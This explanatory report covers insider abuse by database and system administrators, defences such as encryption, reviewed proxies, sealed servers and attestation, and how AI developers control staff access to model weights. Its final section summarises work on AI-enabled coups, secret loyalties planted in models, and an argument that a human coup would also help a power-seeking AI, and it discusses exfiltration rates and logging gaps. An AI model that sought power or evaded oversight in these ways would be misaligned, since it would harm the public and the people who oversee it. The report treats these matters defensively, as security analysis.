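|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opexus deletions, 2025 | An engineer's account, still active after dismissal | Enough to link the deletions to one account | Outages at government agencies | Hours to days |
| Opexus password lookup, 2025 | An engineer's right to query the database | Not publicly described, but prosecutors proved the query at trial | Apparently the criminal investigation | Public after about nine months |
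| Certegy, to 2007 | A senior DBA's rights over customer records | The company's own inquiry found no breach | A retailer whose customers received marketing | Several years |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Outsiders' control of payment software and its database | Local records that the attackers could alter, and a copy in New York | A failed printer and queries from New York | About two days after the orders, and a year after the intrusion |
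| Ubiquiti, 2020 | A developer's cloud administrator rights | Access logs with network addresses | Colleagues noticed the intrusion | Weeks, then about three months to the search of his home |
| Labor board, 2025 | Alleged: high-privilege accounts exempt from logging | Disputed | A whistleblower | Alleged events reported within weeks, with no official finding |

Abuse was discovered fastest when databases or money went missing, and slowest when people only read or copied data. Certegy might never have known without the retailer. Snowden's copying at the NSA, which went on for about nine months, also fits this pattern. Five or six cases can't establish a rule, but the difference is unsurprising because reading or copying data leaves no discrepancy to notice.

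### What wider data can and can't add

Two studies by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined larger groups of insiders. The first, in 2004, covered 23 incidents, mostly fraud, at banks and other financial firms. Only 23% of the offenders had technical jobs, and most used ordinary commands that their work allowed. People with no responsibility for security, many of them customers, detected 61% of the incidents.

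The second study, in 2005, covered 49 cases of sabotage by a very different group of offenders. About 86% had technical jobs, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when hired. By the time of the attack, most had left the organisation and fewer than half still had authorised access. In most cases, the victim noticed only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working. The Opexus case, twenty years later, was similar to these.

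Together, the studies suggest that a company worried about fraud should look beyond its DBAs, because clerks and managers can commit a great deal of it through the application itself. DBAs and system administrators matter more for sabotage, and the obvious defence against former employees is to remove their access promptly.

In the second half of 2024, a rogue employee or other insider was behind 27 (6.7%) of the 404 malicious incidents known to Australia's privacy regulator, according to an Information Age article. The same article reports a survey by Fortinet, a security vendor, in which 77% of 883 professionals said their organisations had lost data because of insiders in the previous 18 months.

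These figures are compatible because the Australian one is a share of malicious incidents, whereas Fortinet's is a share of respondents reporting at least one loss, which could have resulted from a careless mistake. Fortinet also benefits from concern about insiders. The regulator's figure is the better guide to malicious acts, but it does not separate DBAs from other employees, and organisations can report only the incidents they know about.

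That last limitation affects every source here, including court cases. Undetected abuse is in no dataset, and it probably differs from detected abuse. In a hypothetical year, administrators commit 20 deletions and 200 improper lookups, and their employers discover 95% of the deletions but only 5% of the lookups. The resulting dataset contains 19 deletions and 10 lookups, so a researcher would conclude that about two-thirds of abuse is deletion, when the true share is about 9%.

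The same bias affects estimates of how long discovery takes. If half of all improper lookups come to light within a year and the rest never do, a study of known cases will find that victims discover lookups within a year. The study will also include more careless offenders than careful ones, because a person whose home address never appears in a log is less likely to end up in court.

More cases of the same kind won't correct this, but organisations could get a better estimate by testing themselves. Somebody outside the DBA team could arrange a set of unauthorised lookups of invented records, tell only a senior manager, and count how many the monitoring staff report. If they report two out of twenty, the company has a rough detection rate of 10% for that type of lookup, which is a much better reason to worry than an empty incident list.

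## Can administrators be denied access altogether?

Organisations can keep administrators away from much of the data they look after, and some large ones do. The aim is then to remove administrators' general access rather than record how they use it. This is most valuable for confidential data, because employers rarely detect improper reading. An organisation can encrypt data with keys its administrators don't hold, replace logins with reviewed tools, or run machines that have no operator login. Each method makes some work harder and still requires trust in somebody, such as the hardware maker.

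Google used to let engineers log in to its servers remotely, and it built a central system to log those sessions and search them for malicious commands. But Google describes detection as "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation", and it later removed remote login access from most of its staff.

### Keeping the keys from the DBA

Ordinary database encryption gives little protection against a DBA because the engine holds the key. Always Encrypted, a feature Microsoft introduced with SQL Server 2016, encrypts chosen columns before the data reaches the database and never gives the engine the keys. Microsoft's paper *Azure SQL Database Always Encrypted* (Antonopoulos, Arasu and colleagues, 2020) presents the feature as a way to outsource database administration without showing administrators the data.

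Suppose the payroll company encrypts its salary column. When a clerk enters 58,000, software on the application's side encrypts the number and sends the result to the database. When she reopens the record, the same software decrypts it. The database stores the column's key only in encrypted form, and the master key that decrypts it is in a separate key store.

A DBA who looks up a colleague's salary now sees a meaningless string. So does a system administrator who restores a copied backup, an attack Oracle Database Vault could not prevent. A stolen service account password is also much less useful without access to the master key. But whoever runs the application server or the key store may still be able to read every salary, so the company gains little if the DBAs run those too.

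The main drawback is that the database can't calculate with numbers it can't read. Microsoft offers two kinds of encryption. Deterministic encryption turns the same value into the same string every time, so the database can search for exact matches. Randomized encryption gives a different string each time. Antonopoulos and colleagues show both in a table of bank accounts. Two balances of 200 look unrelated under randomized encryption, while two accounts at the Seattle branch have identical branch codes under deterministic encryption. If the payroll company used deterministic encryption, a DBA could tell which colleagues earned the same as he did.

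A later version, released with SQL Server 2019, adds a secure enclave, a protected area of memory where the server can work on decrypted data without its administrators being able to see it.

| What the payroll company wants from the database | Deterministic | Randomized | Randomized, with an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one named employee's salary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find everyone who earns exactly 58,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
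| Find everyone who earns more than 60,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Add up all the salaries | No | No | No, so the application has to decrypt them and do the sum |

Microsoft lists many other restrictions. Encrypted columns don't work with full-text search, some kinds of replication, or change data capture, which records changes to a table. A company might therefore have to give up one of its records of changes in order to hide the data.

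Encrypting an existing database was also slow in the first version, because the data had to travel to a machine that held the key and back. Antonopoulos and colleagues say this could take up to a week for databases of a terabyte or more, which ruled the feature out for many customers. An enclave avoids the round trip. Customers of the first version, who included banks and insurers, mostly encrypted only personal details such as names and social security numbers.

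Always Encrypted keeps data secret but does not guarantee that it is correct. Without the key, the DBA in the payroll example couldn't create a valid encrypted salary of 64,000, but could still delete a salary or put back an old one. The company would need auditing or a ledger to catch that.

### Replacing logins with reviewed tools

Encryption hides particular columns, but administrators also need to restart servers, install software and repair faults. Google handles this work with a set of principles and tools called Zero Touch Prod ("prod" is short for production, the live systems). Every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited emergency route.

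Engineers do much of the remaining manual work through safe proxies, which Google describes roughly as follows:

1. The engineer sends a command to the proxy instead of logging in to the server.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks whether the engineer may run that command.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for a second authorised person to approve it.
4. The proxy has the command carried out and returns the result.

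Except in emergencies, the server accepts administrative connections only from the safe proxy. This resembles a PAM gateway, but a gateway typically opens a session in which a DBA can type anything, whereas a safe proxy can limit the DBA to a fixed list of commands. A proxy for the payroll database could offer commands to restart it or rebuild an index, but none to read a salary. The proxy can also limit how quickly anyone retrieves data, which makes bulk copying harder.

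An engineer who can't log in might still change the software so that it leaks data. Google therefore requires a colleague to review code and settings before they reach most live systems, and its servers check that each program comes from reviewed code.

Google justified Zero Touch Prod largely by the accidents it would prevent. It estimates that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated, according to *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk by two Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019). Google decided which kinds of outage were relevant, read a sample of its internal reports on past outages, and extrapolated to the rest. The engineers' slides give the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", so it may not apply to every outage at the company. They add that the expected savings were much larger than the cost of adoption, but give no amounts.

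The 13% figure is Google's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how much insider abuse the tools prevent. It is still useful to security teams elsewhere, because it gives managers a reason to pay for such tools even if they don't suspect their staff.

Czapiński and Wolafka also show why access becomes more dangerous as a company grows. They assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage:

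chance of at least one major outage = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

Here n is the number of engineers with dangerous access. For a team of 14, the chance is about 1.4%. For 100 such teams, or 1,400 engineers, it is about 75%. The 0.1% is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to dishonesty, so a company that trusts each administrator almost completely should still expect trouble if it has enough of them.

Google says that most of its production services used the strictest settings by June 2026. Engineers who need more privileges get just-in-time access, usually for less than a day, after a colleague approves it. For the most sensitive roles, someone audits each grant afterwards and looks for a way to make future grants unnecessary. Fujitsu, by contrast, let its whole support centre keep APPSUP for years.

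Google still keeps one route that a person can use alone, in case a fault locks everyone out. It stores the keys for this route offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the full session whenever someone uses them. Some services also have approved exceptions, which Google lists in a risk register. Google doesn't publish how often staff use this route or the exceptions. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, and that number would be the best evidence of whether the system works as described.

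### Machines with no operator login

Customers of a cloud provider also have to worry about the provider's staff, who are privileged users they have never met. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, addressed this in 2017 with the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers. AWS says that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to the host machines or read the memory of a customer's server. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

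AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine these claims. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists seven claims that the review supported, including that no employee can log in to a host and that the system always logs administrative commands. Liguori is an AWS vice president, but NCC Group also published its findings. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review, which is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence that every machine matches it.

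Nitro keeps out Amazon's staff but not the customer's. If the payroll company rented a Nitro server for its database, its own DBA would have the same power as before. To restrict its own staff too, the company can build a sealed server on top of Nitro. For this, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing every interactive login, making the storage read-only and allowing only logged commands.

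Apple took a similar approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers need to read a request to answer it, so encryption alone can't keep the contents from them. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published when the company announced the system in 2024, the servers have no remote login or debugging tools and delete each user's data after replying. Apple reasoned that limits on emergency access are very hard to enforce while someone is using it.

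The servers also have no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine, since an ordinary log might copy a user's private request. A fuller log would create another store of confidential data, with its own administrators.

### How outsiders can check the software

A promise that a machine has no login is worth much more if somebody outside the company can check it. Remote attestation is a way to do so. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* and Apple describe different versions, but the main steps are similar:

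1. The publisher builds the software, calculates a hash of it and makes that hash available. This is the reference measurement.
2. When the machine starts, its security hardware calculates a hash of the software it is loading.
3. The hardware signs the result with a key that the machine's operators can't extract.
4. The client, such as a user's phone or a service that holds decryption keys, checks the signature and compares the two measurements.
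5. If they match, the client sends its data or releases the key, encrypted so that only that machine can use it. If they don't match, it refuses.

Suppose the payroll company seals its database server and sets the key service to release the salary key only to that exact software. If a DBA later adds a login, the software's measurement changes the next time the server starts, and the service withholds the key. AWS customers have been able to do this for ordinary rented servers only since September 2025. Before then, according to AWS (2025), they could remove their own administrators' access but could not verify that a particular server had that configuration. The company must also prevent the DBA from editing the key service's rules, since anyone who can approve a new measurement can give different software access to the key.

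Attestation has two limits. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the measurement reflects the machine's state when it started, so it doesn't reveal changes made while the machine is running, which is one reason to use read-only storage. A match also proves only that the machine loaded the published software. Software with a flaw or a deliberate back door will still pass, much as an incomplete log can pass an integrity check.

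Somebody therefore has to inspect the published software. Apple promised to release every production version for inspection, list each one in a tamper-evident public log, and pay researchers who find serious problems. Users' devices send data only to servers running a listed version. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) found that the system was still hard to check. Apple had released only part of the source code, and researchers couldn't rebuild the finished programs from it to check that they matched. Some of the system's behaviour also differed from Apple's documentation. Outsiders can test Apple's promises much better than those of an ordinary cloud service, but doing so takes specialists a lot of work.

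### Showing customers when staff look

Many cloud services still need staff who can reach customer data, but some providers involve the customer when this happens. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of Google staff's access to their content. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer for permission first. If the customer doesn't respond within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

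Both have exceptions, which Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* and Microsoft set out openly:

| Situation | Google Access Transparency | Microsoft Customer Lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency, such as a major outage | Not a listed exception | Microsoft doesn't ask |
| A legal demand for the data | No entry if the law forbids Google to tell the customer | Microsoft doesn't ask |
| Access not aimed at the customer's data | No entry | Microsoft doesn't ask if an engineer sees data by accident while troubleshooting |
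| The provider's automated systems | No entry, but Google requires a security and privacy review of the code | Not a listed exception |
| Access the customer granted through its own settings | No entry here, but a separate audit log records it if the customer has turned that on | Not a listed exception |

The emergency exception matters most because it allows break-glass access that the customer can't refuse. Microsoft says such events are rare and usually don't require customer data, but gives no count. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's products, reported in April that the emergency and legal exceptions still applied. Google's AI platform has further gaps. For instance, Google doesn't log all staff access when customers use their own software packages to serve models they have trained.

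A customer also can't easily test whether either record is complete, because the provider writes it. AWS's managed Kubernetes service, which runs customers' packaged software, works slightly differently. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, anything its staff do through the interface that controls a customer's cluster appears in the customer's own audit log, if the customer has turned it on.

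These records are still worth having. In ordinary cases, they show whether a support engineer opened a customer's files on a given day, and staff who know the customer will see an entry have a good reason not to browse. They are much weaker evidence against a provider that wants to hide something.

### Who still has to be trusted

Attestation moves trust from the administrators to the maker of the security hardware. A dishonest or careless manufacturer could produce a chip that signs false measurements. When Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips, users had to trust Apple for both the hardware and the service. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components able to leak user data must have attestations that rest on at least two independent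 vendors. This requirement applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock to manufacturers. Apple was phasing in the full protections over that summer.

Whoever signs software updates has a similar power. AWS customers can tie a key to one exact version of their software, but they have to change the key's access rule with every update. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes a more convenient option, accepting any version signed with a chosen certificate. Anyone who controls that certificate can give new software access to the data, so signing should require at least two people. Apple alone approves the software for Private Cloud Compute, including in Google's data centres. Its public log wouldn't stop Apple from approving a harmful version, but it would leave evidence for researchers to find.

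Physical access is also a risk, as several attacks on secure hardware published by researchers in 2025 and 2026 showed. Apple had assumed from the start that a skilled attacker with physical possession of a server might extract data from it. Apple photographs each server's components before sealing it, and hides users' identities from the systems that distribute requests, so an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular user's requests to it.

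Mathematical proof can reduce how much customers must take on trust. In 2026 AWS launched a component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that it does so correctly. The proof can't show that the chip underneath behaves as claimed. Wilson (*Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, 2026) accepts that this kind of computing "fundamentally requires trust."

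Losing the ability to debug is the drawback administrators notice most. When a rare fault occurs on a Nitro machine, AWS staff can't examine it in place and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. Google turns off the memory snapshots that programs normally save when they crash, because these could contain powerful keys, even though this makes faults harder to diagnose. Antonopoulos and colleagues list errors inside an enclave among their engineering problems, since support staff have to explain a failure without seeing the data that caused it.

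Large cloud providers can run a fully sealed system, one that administrators cannot get into, more easily than most organisations can, because they have huge numbers of similar machines and can afford spare ones for testing. A payroll company with one database and two DBAs would struggle to do this, but it would get much of the benefit by encrypting the salary column and giving control of the key store to somebody other than the DBAs.

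## How do AI developers control staff access to weights, and does the comparison hold?

Some AI developers say they require a second person to approve access to model weights and restrict how data leaves the computers that store the weights. Almost all the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has described its controls in some detail, but in 2025 it excluded employees who can reach its weights from the scope of its security standard.

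AI developers log the use of their products, but some staff can bypass those logs by using or copying the underlying model directly, much as database administrators can bypass an application's audit trail. The comparison is weaker for theft, because a stolen copy of the weights can do more lasting harm than a stolen payroll file but is much larger and harder to use.

### Why a few people with access matter

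Customers use a model through a product that can log their requests and refuse some of them. An employee who can load the weights directly may be able to run the model without either safeguard, or give someone else a copy of the weights. A rival company or foreign government with a copy would save the cost of training its own model.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, considers an extreme case in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize power over a country. According to its summary, even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace those people would remove this check. The summary lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

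An insider might have exclusive use of the most capable systems or give a model a secret loyalty. Because a secret loyalty usually requires changing the weights and exclusive use does not, a developer worried about both has to know who altered a model as well as who ran it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also want governments to increase oversight of these projects. Internal records matter most for the rules against misuse, which a company can hardly enforce if it doesn't know what its staff asked the model to do. A DBA's manager can put another team in charge of the log, but if an AI company's leaders are the most likely offenders, the people who run the log work for the people it should record.

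One reader objected that a takeover by people would reduce the chance of a takeover by AI systems as much as the chance of no takeover. If so, preventing coups would do somewhat less good than it seems. Someone disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, replying that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily use other people to control it, so the attempt would also help an AI system that wanted power for itself. The reply is more convincing, although neither side has real cases as evidence.

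Developers sometimes make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which follow harmful instructions instead of refusing. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that companies could use other versions for internal work, train helpful-only ones when a test requires them, and delete those weights afterwards. This would leave fewer dangerous copies to monitor.

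### Access to weights and use of the model

A company can record who read, copied or loaded the weights file without recording what staff asked the model to do and what it produced, or vice versa.

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks a question through a developer's product on Monday. On Tuesday, a researcher loads the same model for an experiment and asks it 500 questions. On Wednesday, an engineer copies the weights to another storage system. The developer logs activity in its product and storage, as well as the jobs that run on its computers.

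| Event | Product log | Storage log | Computing log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks a question | The customer's account, the question and the answer | Nothing new, because the product loaded the weights earlier | The product's servers running as usual |
| Researcher runs the model | Nothing | A read of the weights by the researcher's job | The researcher's name, the time and the number of chips |
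| Engineer copies the weights | Nothing | The engineer's login and the file | Little or nothing |

The storage log would show Wednesday's copy, but none of the three logs contains Tuesday's 500 questions. To record them, the company would have to build logging into the software that runs experiments, and the researchers may have written that software themselves.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require, separated safe use by customers and employees ("deployment standards") from the protection of weights ("security standards"). Before October 2024, the policy also said that developers must avoid interacting with a model in ways that could bypass monitoring, which comes close to requiring complete monitoring of internal use.

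### What developers say they do

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, gave developers a common scale for the security of weights. It defines five levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Insiders appear at level 3, alongside organised criminals. Google DeepMind later used these levels in its safety framework to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities, while Anthropic wrote a separate standard.

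Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for controlling access to weights. Under the plan, nobody would keep permanent, high-level access. An employee who needed access would confirm it on a hardware security device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, then receive the narrowest possible rights for a limited time. Researchers would have tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Staff and automated systems would monitor access.

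This is privileged access management applied to weights. The plan also included fake weights as bait. These work much like fake customer records in a database, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open either.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, described more than 100 controls under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-party authorisation for access to weights, which is a form of two-person control, although the second person might approve the request without watching what follows. Anthropic had also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

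Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers its ASL-3 standard covered, but promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk". A footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state until 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the policy applied it to any insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An ordinary engineer without any skill in espionage would qualify through the job alone, so the standard excluded the staff who have access to weights. Anthropic still restricted these staff, since two-party authorisation mainly affects people with such access, but it did not promise that its controls would stop a dishonest one.

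Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May. It now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, as well as reports on the risks of its models. The exclusion is therefore good evidence of what the company was willing to promise in 2025, but not necessarily of its commitments today.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company fell short even of the 2025 standard. The wider dispute is partly about employees of the firms that run Anthropic's data centres. The policy can be read as treating them as suppliers rather than insiders, although some could presumably reach the machines. Public documents can't settle whether the controls were good enough.

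Other developers have given shorter accounts. In June 2024 OpenAI said that several people had to approve access to storage holding sensitive weights, and that its research systems could send data only to listed destinations. It withheld details of how it detects intrusions. In August 2025 xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information, but gave few details.

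Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, because a complete list of alarms would help an intruder. Information about how many employees can access the weights, and how often they do so, seems less useful to an intruder.

### Stated controls and audited controls

These accounts describe controls the companies say they have, and outsiders have published little to confirm them. Anthropic acknowledged in its ASL-3 report that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' practices with the European code's security measures. Such a comparison can show which measures companies have adopted on paper, but testing the controls would require access to the companies' systems.

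The difference matters because organisations can be wrong about their own controls, as the NSA and Fujitsu were. A description of the intended controls would not have revealed the problem in either case.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust can also approve the choice of reviewer. This is a useful step towards an audit, but a reviewer could assess a risk report without checking who can access the weights.

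### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for companies that develop advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised the state's RAISE Act, uses the same words about weights, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

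| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | The company describes how it protects unreleased weights from them | The same, "in detail" | The same as California |
| Internal use | The company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
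| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

None of these provisions sets a minimum control on insiders, such as two-person approval. The rules on internal use also do not require a log of what each employee asks a model to do. The summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

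The duty to report stolen weights is also narrow. Accessing or copying weights without authorisation counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under that heading, even if the copy was still in circulation.

The financial penalties are modest for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York and for any violation in California. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the laws cover. Some companies may worry more about having to correct a false public statement.

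*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

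This should produce much better evidence than a company's own statement. But the auditor mainly checks compliance with the law, which largely means checking whether the company has written a framework and followed it. If the framework excluded employees with weight access, as Anthropic's security standard did in 2025, an auditor might find substantial compliance without testing whether one of those employees could take a copy of the weights.

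The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insider threats among the code's security measures. The protection required depends on the "Security Goal" the developer has specified. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code covers physical security and insider risks.

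The code addresses insiders more directly than the state laws do, because it includes protection against insiders as a measure to implement. Developers still have some freedom to decide which insiders this covers, which is why Anthropic's definitions mattered so much.

### How Google discovered Linwei Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential designs for AI chips and data-centre software. His prosecution is useful evidence of how a large AI company monitors employees with legitimate access to valuable files, although it did not involve model weights.

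The original indictment in *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024) describes fairly extensive monitoring. Google restricted the most sensitive information to staff who needed it for their work, and it logged file transfers. Software and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee connecting from one place while a door record showed them in another. Ding nevertheless uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, in a way that avoided immediate detection.

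Google did detect another set of uploads, from 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention the earlier files or his roles at two Chinese technology companies. He resigned on 26 December.

Three days later, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing. He had presented himself to investors there as the head of a start-up. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Camera footage also showed that door records had wrongly placed him at his US office while he was in China.

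The logs contained enough detail to reconstruct the uploads once somebody had a reason to search them. Google already had a reason on 8 December, but apparently accepted Ding's explanation without looking back far enough. A rule that any confirmed unauthorised upload triggers a full search of the person's history might have exposed the rest three weeks earlier. It would not have helped during the year when he made most of the uploads, because nothing had yet raised an alarm.

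The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The theft convictions stood, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

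*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one year in prison, less a day. He is appealing. The US State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling. A better-organised thief could presumably have done at least as well, so this is not reassuring about Google's monitoring.

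### Where the comparison holds

An AI developer's product is in the same position as the payroll application. Beneath it, software loads the weights under its own account, much like a service account, and engineers maintain the servers and storage. Some of those engineers may also run the logging system. Even a tamper-evident product log would not record the researcher's experiment or the engineer's copy of the weights.

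AI developers also have something like backups. During training, a company regularly saves the weights so that it can resume after a fault, and research teams may make further copies for tests. A version saved late in training can be nearly as capable as the finished model. A company that guards only the version customers use makes the same mistake as an organisation that audits its database but not its backup tapes.

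The obstacles to tighter control are similar too. Researchers who lose direct access may find that familiar tools stop working, and waiting an hour for approval is a nuisance during a failed training run. DBAs had the same complaints about Oracle Database Vault.

### Where weights are harder to protect

A thief needs to copy the weights only once, because they stay as capable as they were on the day of the theft, although newer models may overtake them. Payroll data goes out of date, so someone who wants next year's salaries has to return, which gives the company another chance to notice. In the earlier monitoring example, the company had about a 61% chance of catching at least one of ten improper acts, but only a 9% chance if there was just one.

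The copy can then run on somebody else's computers, where the developer has no logs. The developer can't revoke the copy as it could a stolen password. Discovering the theft a year later may help convict the thief but won't recover the weights, so detection has to be much faster to prevent harm.

Copying model weights, like copying a database backup, leaves the original unchanged, so there is no discrepancy to find. The thefts at Certegy were discovered because a retailer noticed their effects, but someone who stole weights and used them privately might produce no such effects.

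The number of people who need access is another problem. An alarm for every direct read may suit a payroll database, but many AI researchers need to load weights to retrain a model or study how it works internally.

If 300 researchers each load weights five times a day, an alarm for every load would go off 1,500 times a day. The analyst in the earlier example, who could examine 40 alerts a day, would get through fewer than 3% of them. Anthropic planned tools that would let researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights file. Such tools would reduce direct reads and make the remaining ones easier to check, but some research will still need deeper access than they allow.

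### Where weights are easier to protect

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that payroll companies don't have. Anthropic uses its limits on outgoing data for this reason. The shortest time in which somebody could send a file out is:

time = size of file ÷ permitted rate

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A file of 10,000 employees' salaries might take up about 1 megabyte. The speeds below are invented, and each is the total for all data leaving the protected systems.

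| Permitted rate | Time to send the payroll file | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | Less than a hundredth of a second | About 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | Less than a tenth of a second | About 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | Less than a second | About 18.5 days |

At the lowest rate, the security team would have more than two weeks to notice an unusual flow of data, while the payroll file would be copied before anyone could react. But storing each weight less precisely can reduce a model to a quarter of its size, which would cut the transfer from 18.5 days to under five. The company therefore has to base its limit on the smallest version that would still be useful.

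A developer also has to move weights quickly itself, for instance to a new data centre, so it can't slow every route. Each fast route needs its own approval and log. Network limits don't stop somebody from carrying weights out on a storage device. The NSA had difficulty reducing the number of people authorised to use removable media, which suggests that such permissions need regular attention.

Weights are also useful on fewer machines than payroll data, which tends to spread into spreadsheets, reports and emails. A large model runs at a reasonable speed only on servers with suitable chips, so a company has a realistic chance of listing every system that should hold the weights. It could keep them encrypted elsewhere and use attestation to release the key only to servers running approved software. The list will still be long for a developer that serves customers from many data centres, some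 of which belong to other companies.

Unauthorised changes to weights may also be easier to detect than changes to payroll. A salary table changes every day, but a finished model should stay the same until the company replaces it. Comparing its hash with one held by an outside party would reveal any alteration. This doesn't help during training, when the weights change constantly. If an employee gave the model a secret loyalty at that stage, the hash of the finished model would be computed from the altered weights, and every later check would pass.

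Finally, a thief needs expensive computers to run a large model. This is a serious obstacle for one employee acting alone, although renting chips would lower it, and a minor one for a government or a rival AI company. A researcher who misuses a model inside the developer has to run it on machines the company owns or rents, so the company can compare its computing log with its list of approved projects as at least a rough check for unapproved use.

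An account of chip use won't reveal small amounts of misuse. If a model needs 16 chips and the company has 20,000, running one copy uses 0.08% of them. An employee with an approved project could probably pass that off as an ordinary experiment, unless the company also recorded what the employee asked the model to do.
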